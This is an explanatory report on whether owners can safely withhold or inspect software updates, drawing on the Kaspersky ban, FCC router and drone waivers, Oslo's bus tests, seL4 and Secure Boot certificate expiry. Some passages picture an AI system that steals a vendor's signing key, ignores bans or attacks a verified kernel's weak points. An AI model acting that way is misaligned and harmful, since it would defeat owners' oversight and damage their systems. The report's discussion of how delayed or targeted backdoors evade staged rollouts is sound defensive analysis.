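If reviewers miss a problem, the vendor can still limit how many customers it affects by using a staged rollout, which sends the update to a small group first. For example, a vendor with 100,000 customers might send an update to 1% of them on the first day, 10% by the second and everyone by the fourth. If the update crashes computers immediately, the vendor can stop after 1,000 customers. CrowdStrike couldn't do this because it sent its faulty file to everyone at the same time.

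Staged rollout works badly against code with a delayed start. If the update in this example contained a backdoor that stayed inactive for 12 days, as SUNBURST did, every customer would have installed it nine days before the first copy became active. The vendor could extend the rollout to a month, but an attacker who knew the schedule could set the delay to two months.

Code that acts only against chosen victims can also pass. The SolarWinds attackers broke into only a small fraction of the organisations that had downloaded an affected version. If SolarWinds had first sent the update to a random 1% of its customers, and the attackers had 100 targets, the first group would have had a 37% chance of containing none of them. Even if it had contained one, someone at that organisation would have had to notice the intrusion. An attacker who controlled the vendor's distribution system could also choose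 a first group that contained no targets, or skip the stages.

A slower rollout also gives outside attackers more time to use patch diffing against customers who have not yet received the update. A vendor can therefore release new features gradually, but it has to send an urgent patch to everyone quickly, with little chance to learn from the first group.

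## What happened when governments and operators blocked or inspected updates?

Signature checks and staged rollouts do little to protect an owner who distrusts the vendor. In 2024 the US government cut off updates from an antivirus maker it distrusted, and a later US rule nearly cut off updates to foreign-made drones and home routers already in use. Oslo's public transport authority decided to keep receiving updates for its Chinese-made buses, but to delay and inspect the updates first.

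These cases are the closest real tests of withholding updates supplied by a distrusted source. The distrusted parties were human organisations, which stand to lose business and usually obey bans, so the cases are better evidence of the drawbacks of withholding updates than of how well it would work against an AI system.

### The ban on Kaspersky

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus and security products. The company's founder and chief executive lives in Russia, where it also develops much of its software. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), the Russian government could make Kaspersky put malicious code into an update or withhold updates from chosen customers, because Russian law obliges companies to help the country's intelligence services. Antivirus programs recognise malware from short descriptions of it, so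 a customer who received new descriptions late would be open to attacks that other customers' copies could stop.

The Bureau also argued that Kaspersky could do harm without sending any malicious code. Kaspersky's program runs in the kernel and reports back on the computers it protects, so the company could tell Russian hackers which devices had which flaws. Refusing updates would not stop the installed program from reporting, so the owner would have to remove it or block its connections.

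Kaspersky disputed the findings and offered to change its US staffing and operations and to add technical safeguards. The Bureau replied that employees abroad would still have access to customers' systems, and that the safeguards did not address the risk of Kaspersky deliberately withholding malware signatures. The Bureau's detailed answers are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge whether it rejected a workable form of inspection. The public text describes what Kaspersky could do and reports no case of a malicious Kaspersky update.

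From 20 July 2024, the US banned Kaspersky from making new agreements with US customers. From 29 September, Kaspersky also could not send US customers malware signatures or new program code, or run the cloud service that collects suspicious files from their computers. The ban also covered other companies' products that contained Kaspersky's code, whose users might not know they were receiving Kaspersky's updates. Training, consulting and threat reports remained legal if they were purely informational.

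The ban applied to Kaspersky, and its customers could keep using its products. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security said customers who did so would face no penalty but would assume the risk themselves. After 29 September, their antivirus software would no longer receive updates to detect new malware.

The Bureau allowed updates for three months so that customers had time to find a replacement. This kept open an update channel that it considered an unacceptable risk, and gave anyone planning to misuse the channel a deadline. An immediate cut-off would have closed the channel but left customers with outdated protection before many of them had heard of the ban.

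### An update that replaced the product

On 19 September, ten days before the deadline, Kaspersky used its updater to replace its own program with UltraAV on US customers' Windows computers. UltraAV came from Pango Group, a US company that had agreed to take over Kaspersky's nearly one million US customers. According to SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky's US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent*, some people complained that they could not uninstall UltraAV, or that it came back after a restart. Nobody knows how many people had these problems.

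Kaspersky had begun emailing customers about the move on 5 September. In one email, quoted in SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*, Kaspersky promised that UltraAV would send instructions for activating a new account. Many customers missed the emails, and those who read them could reasonably have expected that nothing would change until they acted. UltraAV said Kaspersky's program had also displayed notices about the move, but SecurityWeek reported that no notification appeared on customers' computers before the removal.

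Both companies said they wanted to avoid a gap in protection. The concern was reasonable, because customers who ignored the emails would otherwise have stopped receiving malware signatures ten days later. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to Kaspersky installing another product without warning or consent, though not to it removing its own software. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, saw the episode as proof that Kaspersky had had total control of its customers' machines.

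Joyce was right about the capability, but many other vendors whose software updates automatically and runs with high privileges have it too. The replacement is not evidence that Kaspersky ever misused its access for Russia, because the company acted openly, with a US partner, while the ban still allowed it to send updates. The episode shows how much owners allow a vendor to do when they leave automatic updates on. A signature check would not have stopped this update, because it came from the real vendor.

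Customers complained publicly as soon as UltraAV appeared, so anyone who had delayed program updates by a week could have read about the replacement and chosen another product.

Banning one country's software does not protect against an outsider taking over a trusted vendor's update channel. SecurityWeek reported, for example, that hackers compromised a MicroWorld Technologies update server and sent a malicious file to users of the company's eScan antivirus.

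### How a US rule nearly stopped patches for routers and drones

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise most electronic devices before they can be sold in the United States. It refuses new authorisations for anything on its Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. The list began with particular companies, such as the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, but in December 2025 the FCC started adding whole categories of foreign-made products. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the new entries are widely understood to be aimed at China, although they apply to every foreign country.

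In March 2026, the FCC added foreign-made home routers to its Covered List (FCC, 2026). A router connects a home's devices to the internet, so whoever controls it can watch or redirect their traffic. The security agencies feared that foreign suppliers could give their governments a built-in backdoor into homes and businesses. They also noted that attackers had exploited vulnerabilities in foreign-made routers, including in three large campaigns against US infrastructure, Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon. The entry covers routers with any major stage of production abroad, including design, regardless of the maker's nationality. Most routers in US homes and businesses are made in foreign factories.

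The threat to updates came from a separate FCC rule change in October 2025. FCC rules let manufacturers make "permissive changes" to an authorised device without applying for a new authorisation, and software updates can count as such changes. The revised rules prohibited permissive changes to equipment on the Covered List. When the FCC then listed whole categories of product, the restriction also applied to devices that people already owned. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) acknowledged that this would block even security updates, and suspended the restriction for routers on the day the FCC listed them.

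The FCC has issued a similar waiver for each category:

| Foreign-made product | Added to the list | First waiver | Updates allowed until at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and their critical components | 22 December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 1 January 2029 |
| Home routers | 23 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 1 January 2029 |
| Advanced robots and power inverters | 28 July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | 1 January 2029 |

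For up to 30 days, between the listing and the first waiver, the rules formally barred manufacturers from patching drones already in use. The waivers for drones and routers were due to end in early 2027. On 8 May 2026 the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) moved both dates to 2029. It also expanded the waivers, which had covered only Class I changes, to include Class II changes. Class I changes do not worsen the characteristics that the FCC approved, while Class II changes can worsen them and require test results.

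According to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers*, the FCC argued that blocking security patches could create cybersecurity risks. The notice itself is more cautiously worded. In it, the FCC cites the continued safe operation of the devices and the public interest in updates that reduce harm to consumers, such as by patching vulnerabilities.

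The stronger argument is still good, because blocking patches would have worsened one of the problems that led to the listing. In January 2024 the US Justice Department said most of the routers in a network used by Volt Typhoon were vulnerable because their manufacturers no longer patched them.

### What the FCC's waivers allow through

The waivers cover any software update that reduces harm to US consumers, including updates that keep a device working or make it compatible with a new operating system. A manufacturer generally does not have to tell the FCC about a Class I change. It must submit test results for a Class II change, but these show whether the device still meets the FCC's technical requirements and are unlikely to reveal a hidden function. A foreign manufacturer can therefore keep sending new code to routers in US homes without a government check for backdoors.

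This policy is odd for a government that fears backdoors, because it bars the manufacturer's new models but lets the manufacturer keep updating the older ones already in people's homes. Retailers can also keep selling the older models. The policy makes more sense as a judgement about which danger is greater now. Attackers are already exploiting unpatched routers, while a malicious update from a manufacturer is so far mostly a fear. If a manufacturer did send one, the waivers would be a serious weakness, and revoking them would protect only devices that had not yet installed it.

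The place of production is also a crude measure of trust. A US company that assembles its routers in Vietnam is on the same list as a manufacturer influenced by a hostile government, and stopping both companies' patches would harm many customers for little gain. The FCC now treats the two cases somewhat differently. According to Dickinson Wright's *The FCC Looks Inside the Box*, an order from July 2026 requires companies named on the list to obtain full certification for any modification, while the update waivers for foreign-made drones and routers stay in place. The FCC has also proposed formally dividing the list into entries based on the producer and entries based on the place of production.

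In July the FCC (2026) proposed a permanent solution that would let installed equipment keep receiving software and hardware updates. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reported in November that the proposal was still pending.

The FCC has had to make exceptions for hardware too. Mondaq's *FCC Allows Limited Hardware Changes to Covered List Routers* describes waivers that let manufacturers replace memory modules and discontinued parts, because they could not otherwise have kept making models the FCC had already authorised. In October the FCC also gave Intel permission for one year to modify automated vehicles in its factories. A rule against all changes proved hard to apply to products people depended on, even before any of the original waivers had expired.

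### Oslo's buses

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, investigated the problem on a smaller scale in 2025. It took two electric buses into a mountain, where rock isolated them from outside networks, and examined how their manufacturers could connect to them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old model from the Dutch company VDL.

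Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could update its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. The same connection gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so the tests did not support the fear that they could send pictures to China. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

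Ruter found a possible attack route but no sign that anyone had used it. The test covered one bus from each company, and the buses differed in age as well as origin. A newer VDL bus might also have had remote updates, so the result does not show that Dutch buses are generally safer than Chinese ones.

Yutong replied in November 2025 that it obeyed the laws of the countries where its vehicles operated. It said that it stored data from its vehicles in the EU in Frankfurt, protected the data with encryption and access controls, and used it only to maintain and improve the vehicles. This mainly addressed fears of spying. A company that handles customers' data properly can still send a harmful update by choice, under government pressure or after an intruder takes over its systems. Experts had also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform whose customers included Yutong. The platform's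 provider has since fixed them, but they show why Yutong's good intentions could not rule out a harmful update.

Ruter planned to delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reached the Yutong bus, rather than refuse them. The bus had only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter could put a barrier there. It also planned to build firewalls to maintain local control of the buses, and promised stricter security requirements for future purchases. Ruter said it was already putting these measures in place but gave no completion date.

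Even a short delay could be useful against a command to stop the buses. An attacker who wanted to halt hundreds of buses in the morning rush hour would have to predict when Ruter would let the command through. Ruter could also cut the connection as soon as the first few buses failed, so the rest would never receive the command.

An update with a hidden function is a harder problem. If Yutong encrypts its updates, Ruter can use a barrier on the connection to measure an update's size and arrival time, but it cannot read the contents without Yutong's help. Even if Ruter could read the file, it would have the same difficulty checking it as any customer without the source code. Ruter has not explained how it will examine updates or what would lead it to reject one. If a bus was delivered with harmful code already in it, the barrier could at least block a later signal meant to activate that code.

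Ruter warned that this opportunity might not last. The experts it consulted compared the electronics of current buses to those of a car from 2016. As manufacturers add driver assistance and link more systems together, a bus may have several external connections, and an operator may no longer be able to cut one off without disabling something the driver needs.

Buying only buses without remote updates would avoid the problem but make patching slower. If a city had 300 such buses and its mechanics could update ten a night, a patch would take 30 nights to reach the whole fleet. An attacker would find it harder to reach the buses, but one who got access, for example through a mechanic's laptop, could use the flaw for up to a month after the patch came out.

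### Laws that encourage or restrict updates

European law favours automatic updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for most products that contain software and can connect to other devices or networks. Its main obligations apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must turn on automatic security updates by default where these suit the product. They must also tell users about available updates, let them postpone installation and give them a clear way to opt out.

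The Act therefore lets users withhold updates, but they have to choose to do so. It doesn't go as far as the "right to not update" that some researchers have proposed, since users may still bear the consequences of refusing. According to the preamble, automatic updates are not appropriate everywhere, for example in industrial settings where an unexpected update could interrupt operations.

Another provision requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. A customer could then more easily install the patches and withhold the new features, and would have less new code to trust.

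In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security banned certain car software from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control. The ban covers passenger vehicles from model year 2027, and only their software for automated driving and for communicating with the outside world. It does not cover heavier vehicles such as city buses.

The rule makes an exception for software that existed before 17 March 2026. A carmaker may keep using it, even if a Chinese company wrote it, as long as no supplier under Chinese or Russian control maintains, extends or otherwise alters it after that date. The carmaker can still patch this software, but it has to write the patches itself or hire a company that isn't under Chinese or Russian control.

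This approach lets a carmaker keep updating its software without trusting the original supplier's updates, but only if it has the source code and engineers who understand it. Otherwise, the exception may leave the carmaker with old software that nobody is both able and allowed to repair. The exception also treats future changes as more dangerous than existing code, which makes sense if the fear is that a government will put new pressure on a supplier. It offers no protection against a backdoor that the supplier added before the deadline.

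### Total refusal compared with inspection

Refusing all updates is simple to enforce, and it blocks even malicious updates that no inspector would recognise. The harm it causes depends on how easily owners can replace the product. Kaspersky's customers could switch to another antivirus program within an hour, so the US government could end updates after three months. Replacing most of the country's home routers would take years, and the FCC retreated from a ban on patches before the ban had caused much visible harm.

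Inspection lets useful patches through, but it isn't always practical. Ruter is well placed to do it because it controls the buses, each tested Yutong bus has a single outside connection, and a bus can probably run for some time while an update waits. An antivirus product has none of these advantages. CrowdStrike releases at least ten content updates a day. If each took four hours to inspect, inspectors would have at least 40 hours of work every day, and each update would reach customers at least four hours late.

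Inspection also cannot reveal what a vendor withholds. If Kaspersky had withheld a malware signature from one customer, that customer's inspector would have seen only harmless updates, with nothing obviously missing. Comparing them with other customers' updates might have exposed the difference, but only if the others had received the signature. The inability to detect withheld updates was one of the Bureau's main objections to Kaspersky's safeguards. Refusing all updates does not solve this problem either, because the customer still goes without the signature.

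| Situation | Refusing all updates | Inspecting each update |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious update that an inspector would recognise | Blocked | Blocked |
| A malicious update with a well-hidden function | Blocked | Probably installed |
| A patch that the owner needs | Never installed | Installed late |
| Protection that the vendor secretly holds back | Missing | Missing, and hard to notice |
| Harmful code already on the device | Still there | Still there, though a barrier may block signals to it |

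How a block is enforced would matter more against an AI system than it did in these cases. Kaspersky stopped sending updates because the law required it to, and foreign router manufacturers apply for waivers because they want to sell in the United States. An AI system that had stolen a vendor's signing key would have no reason to obey a ban. A list of distrusted companies or countries would not help either if the vendor was a trusted US company. Ruter's barrier depends less on the sender's cooperation, because the operator controls it and can apply it to every supplier. But the barrier is also a computer running software, so it needs updates too.

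## Can a system be run safely without updates?

In March 2021, three months after the SolarWinds attack became public, two computer scientists debated whether customers need software updates. In *SolarWinds and the Challenges of Patching* (Massacci, Jaeger and Peisert, 2021), Fabio Massacci argued that few customers benefit from updates and that everyone should be free to refuse them. Trent Jaeger replied that updates also remove hidden flaws, and that customers cannot do without them.

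### The case for staying unpatched

Massacci, who later co-wrote the study behind the 12% figure, based his argument partly on the release history of SolarWinds' Orion. Of the 16 versions he listed, three contained the SUNBURST backdoor. The earliest of the three applied to nine of Orion's 38 components. A customer who used none of those nine could have stayed on the previous version and avoided the backdoor.

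The same list supports Jaeger, who pointed out that malicious code can arrive in a major release as easily as in an update. One of the three versions, 2020.2, was a full release, so a new customer who installed it in the summer of 2020 got the backdoor without updating anything. Fourteen of the 16 older versions were vulnerable to SUPERNOVA, a separate attack on Orion, so a customer who had stayed on one of them to avoid SUNBURST still needed a fix.

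Massacci wants regulators to give users a legal "right to stay unpatched" and to make vendors liable when damage spreads beyond the flawed component. He expects vendors would then adopt safer designs they now dismiss as impractical. European users will get part of this right in December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act starts requiring manufacturers to let them opt out of automatic updates. Liability would give vendors a reason to limit damage, but they would pay only after an attack. Attackers can also use one customer's unpatched machine against other people who never agreed to the risk.

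Massacci and Jaeger also differ on whether vendors should combine security fixes with new features. Massacci wants them separated so that customers can choose. Jaeger had learned from vendors that they combine them on purpose, to make it harder for attackers to see which changes repair a flaw. That reason is weaker now that an AI system can examine every change in a release with little effort.

### Flaws that old code lacks, and flaws it has always had

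Massacci sums up his technical argument as "No code, no exploit." In 2014, for example, people discovered a flaw in the latest version of Tomcat, a program for running websites. Code from 2011 was not vulnerable because it did not contain the flawed feature, so anyone still running it did not need the 2014 patch.

Withholding updates protects only against flaws that the vendor introduces after the owner stops updating. Older flaws, like the one in OpenBSD that went unnoticed for 27 years, stay in the program. A hypothetical program has 100 undiscovered flaws, and its vendor accidentally adds 10 more each year. One owner stops updating, while another installs a patch for every flaw as soon as somebody discovers it. The table compares the two owners after five years at two rates of discovery.

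| Share of remaining flaws discovered each year | Known flaws in the frozen copy | Undiscovered flaws in the frozen copy | Undiscovered flaws in the updated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41 | 59 | 100 |
| 50% | 97 | 3 | 23 |

At the slower rate, both copies have 100 flaws, but anyone can look up 41 of the frozen copy's, while all of the updated copy's are undiscovered. At the faster rate, which AI systems might bring about, the frozen copy still has 100 flaws, nearly all known, and the updated copy has only about 23. These numbers are invented, and all flaws are counted as equally serious, but known flaws would accumulate in the frozen copy with any realistic numbers.

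An owner who does not patch these flaws has to keep attackers away from them or limit what an attacker can do with them.

### Isolation and air gaps

A system behind an air gap has no network connection to the outside. An attacker cannot find it by searching the internet, send it an exploit over a network or give commands to harmful code already inside. This kind of isolation helped some SolarWinds customers, because SUNBURST could not contact the attackers from servers without internet access.

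Stuxnet, a malicious program that researchers discovered in 2010, probably crossed an air gap to reach Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It could spread on USB drives by exploiting a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons. The flaw was a zero-day, so even a fully updated computer could be infected when somebody opened the drive's folder. Stuxnet then looked for the Siemens software that engineers used to program industrial controllers, and used it to alter the controllers' code. The altered code made centrifuges run at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings.

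The attackers behind Stuxnet could not rely on sending it instructions once it was inside the plant, so they had to learn about the equipment in advance and build in everything the program would need. An air gap can therefore make an attack much harder even if it does not keep malicious code out. A capable AI system might write code that could handle more unexpected conditions, but the code would still need a way into the isolated network.

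People often bring outside data or devices into an isolated plant because their work requires it. An engineer may bring new settings on a USB drive, or connect a maintenance laptop that was on the internet the day before. Each of these is an update channel, often with weaker checks than the vendor's own. The operator can keep one laptop permanently inside the plant and examine every drive at the entrance. If staff only need readings from the plant, they can send them out through a data diode, a link whose hardware carries data in only one direction, so nobody can use it to send an exploit back.

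### Confinement and filtering

Confinement limits what an attacker can do after taking over a program. Massacci argues that an attacker who takes over Microsoft Word should only be able to spoil documents, and one who breaks into Orion's network maps should only be able to redraw them. Jaeger recommends privilege separation, which divides a program into parts with different permissions. In the imaginary document viewer, the part that reads files could run without access to saved passwords or the internet. A malicious title could still run a command, but the command could not send the owner's passwords to a stranger.

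Jaeger acknowledges that privilege separation cannot protect sensitive data that the exposed part needs for its work. Orion, for example, needed extensive access to its customers' networks to monitor them. Confinement also depends on the operating system that enforces it. An attacker who takes over a confined program can try to escape through a flaw in the kernel, so the kernel still needs patches.

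Operators can also filter a program's network traffic. According to Jaeger, firewalls and intrusion detectors missed SUNBURST because its web requests to outside servers looked ordinary. A rule that let Orion contact only SolarWinds' own servers would have blocked those requests. A similar rule would not have stopped the backdoor in M.E.Doc, because its commands came through the vendor's real update server.

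A filter can also block attempts to use a known flaw. The law office with version 2.0 of the document viewer could have its mail server reject any file with a command in its title. This would give some protection until an attacker wrote the command in a form the filter did not recognise. Somebody would also have to write a rule for each newly discovered flaw, so the filter would need updates even if the viewer never received any.

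### Less code and memory-safe languages

Software that isn't installed needs no patches. When the worm SQL Slammer spread in 2003, some of Jaeger's colleagues at IBM Research found that it had compromised their computers through a database server that came with the operating system and that they had never used. Jaeger suggests that features could stay off until needed. Deleting an unused feature is safer still, because an intruder may be able to turn a disabled one back on.

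Changing the programming language could also remove many of the flaws that now need patches. Many operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++, which let a faulty program read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Attackers can often use such an error to run their own code. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java prevent most of these errors through automatic checks. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each attributed about 70% of their serious security flaws to memory errors.

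Other kinds of flaw would remain. Log4Shell was in a component written in Java, and a programmer could make the document viewer's mistake of running text as a command in any language. A memory-safe language would have prevented CrowdStrike's sensor from reading past the end of its list, but the computer could still have crashed if nobody had programmed the sensor to continue safely after the failed check. Rewriting an old program in a new language is also a very large update, which creates new opportunities for mistakes and sabotage.

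### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise specification in every case the proof covers. Testing can only find errors in the cases somebody tries. The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel, meaning it contains only a few basic functions and leaves the rest to other programs.

According to seL4's developers, the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes, and in some configurations they have proved this for the compiled file too. Other proofs establish that the kernel can stop one application from altering another's data, interfering with its access to resources or learning its secrets without permission. The operator still has to set up these permissions correctly.

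The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code since it completed the first proof in 2009. This is the developers' own account, but it is more believable because they also report defects in unverified configurations, such as the one for multiple processors, and small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out where mistakes are still possible:

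- The hardware has to work as the model describes, and nobody may have tampered with it.
- On ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly code have to be correct, as do about 1,200 lines of startup code.
- Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel.
- The proof of confidentiality does not cover timing, so an attacker might work out a secret from how long an operation takes.

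An AI system attacking seL4 would therefore probably be more likely to find a mistake in these areas than in the verified code. It could also attack the applications, which may have as many flaws as applications on any other system. The kernel can isolate a compromised application from the rest of the system but cannot make that application safe.

The original work took about 22 person-years for a kernel with some 8,700 lines of C, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). Changes can also take a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that one new feature took about a person-year to re-verify, although it affected less than 5% of the code. It also cites evidence that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves, so a statement ten times as long would need a proof about 100 times as long.

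Formal verification suits small programs that rarely change, which are also the best candidates for running without updates. A verified program needs fewer patches, and one that rarely changes rarely needs a new proof. A complete proof is far from feasible for a system as large and frequently changed as Windows.

AI systems may make proofs easier to produce. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system kernel. The work took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs. The proof has about 1.6 million lines for a kernel of 6,657 lines, or about 240 lines of proof for each line of code. It applies to the compiled file that the computer runs, so it does not depend on trusting the compiler.

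A separate program, Rocq, checked the proof, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to trust the agents or read all of it. People still have to read the theorem and decide whether it guarantees what they need. This theorem does not rule out one process leaking data to another or guarantee that the system will respond at all. It also holds only if the model of the hardware is accurate.

The 102 days are not directly comparable with seL4's 22 person-years, because the two projects proved different things and the first figure measures elapsed time while the second measures labour. The researchers also had to guide the agents with instructions about three times as long as their paper. Still, verification may soon be practical for more small devices.

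### Restoring a clean copy

Some computers start from a read-only image, a fixed copy of the whole system that running programs cannot change. A public library might use one so that each restart removes whatever the previous visitor installed. If an intruder's code is only in the computer's working memory or temporary files, restarting removes it as well.

The flaw that let the attacker in is part of the image, so it comes back with every restart. If the computer restarts once a day and an automated attack takes ten minutes to break in again, the attacker still controls it more than 99% of the time. Restarting also cannot retrieve stolen data. Some of the attacker's code may survive outside the image, for example in a saved document or in the firmware, the software built into the hardware.

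The image also has to be clean. An owner who made the image from a computer with a backdoored version of M.E.Doc would restore the backdoor each morning. A read-only image works best on a well-isolated computer, where an attacker who loses access may need days or months to get back in.

### When certificates expire

Even a well-protected system can have problems when something outside it changes. For example, Secure Boot on Windows computers relies on certificates stored in the firmware, and three of Microsoft's certificates from 2011 expired in 2026. Microsoft (2025) lists their expiry dates and uses.

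| Expiry date | What the certificate was for |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2026 | Signing changes to the lists of trusted and blocked startup software |
| 27 June 2026 | Signing other companies' startup software, including firmware on add-on cards |
| 19 October 2026 | Signing the program that starts Windows |

Computers kept working after these dates. Microsoft had said in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) that computers without the new certificates would still start and install ordinary Windows updates. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*, published after the October date, gives the same account, but these computers can no longer receive fixes for newly discovered flaws in the startup process. The expiry changed almost nothing at first for someone who was already refusing every update.

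Most owners who withhold updates can still install them later. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026) reports that a computer left offline for months will get the new certificates when it reconnects to Windows Update. Some older models cannot get them. In *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired*, Kundu reports that Dell is not providing the certificates for devices whose support ended before 2026. Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) says that HP removed some models from its list of supported devices because their firmware memory had no room for the new certificates.

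Installing the certificates also caused problems. An administrator with more than 7,000 HP computers said in Microsoft's online question session that a test machine prompted him for its disk recovery key every time he forced the installation. Going back to older firmware solved the problem. In July, Microsoft paused the installation on some computers with known faults, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026). Owners of those computers had good reason to wait, but not to refuse the certificates permanently.

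A different set of certificates, which computers use to verify Windows Update's servers, will expire on 17 May or 19 June 2027, depending on the version of Windows. Pogorelec (2026), in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027*, reports that computers without the replacements will then lose access to Windows Update. Owners of supported versions can restore access by separately downloading and installing the required update. Organisations that distribute updates through their own Windows Server Update Services are not affected. An owner who planned to install patches only in an emergency might not find out until then that the computer can't reach Windows Update.

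### New partners and replacement parts

A system that exchanges data with others can also stop working with them when they change. Many websites no longer accept old encryption methods, so a browser that supports only those methods cannot open those sites. Microsoft plans a 2027 change to how it signs Windows software, and in *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* it advises administrators to ask whether their critical programs accept only particular Microsoft certificates. A security program that has not been updated to recognise the new certificates might reject genuine Windows files.

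Repairs can require new software too. If a graphics card fails, the only replacement on sale may need a driver that the old system lacks. Its firmware may also have a signature that the computer's old Secure Boot certificates cannot verify. Maruccia's *Windows Secure Boot certificates are expiring after more than 15 years* quotes a warning from Microsoft's Nuno Costa that newer hardware and operating systems may eventually fail to load on computers with the old certificates. An owner avoiding all updates should therefore buy spare parts at the start and test that they work.

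### A furnace controller and a law office

A simple furnace controller in a factory could plausibly run for 20 years without an update. Suppose its few thousand lines of code read one temperature sensor and open or close a gas valve. Workers set the temperature with a dial. The controller is in a locked cabinet and has no network connection or USB port, so an attacker would have to enter the factory to reach it. A separate mechanical switch cuts off the gas if the furnace overheats, which limits the damage from a flaw or a hidden function. The factory also has two spare controllers with the same program, and the controller uses no certificates that could expire.

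That would change if somebody added a wireless connection so managers could read the temperature on their phones. Outsiders could then try to exploit the controller's old flaws, and the factory would need either a source of patches or a data diode that let only the readings out.

The law office's computer cannot safely go without updates in the same way. Its staff have to open documents from strangers and visit websites, so an air gap would stop them working. The computer's operating system and browser contain far too much code for anyone to verify completely. Confining its programs would help, but they need access to the clients' files that a thief would want. Restoring the computer every night would not undo a theft that had already happened. The office could wait a few days for most updates, but within months the computer would have many known flaws that an attacker could exploit by email.
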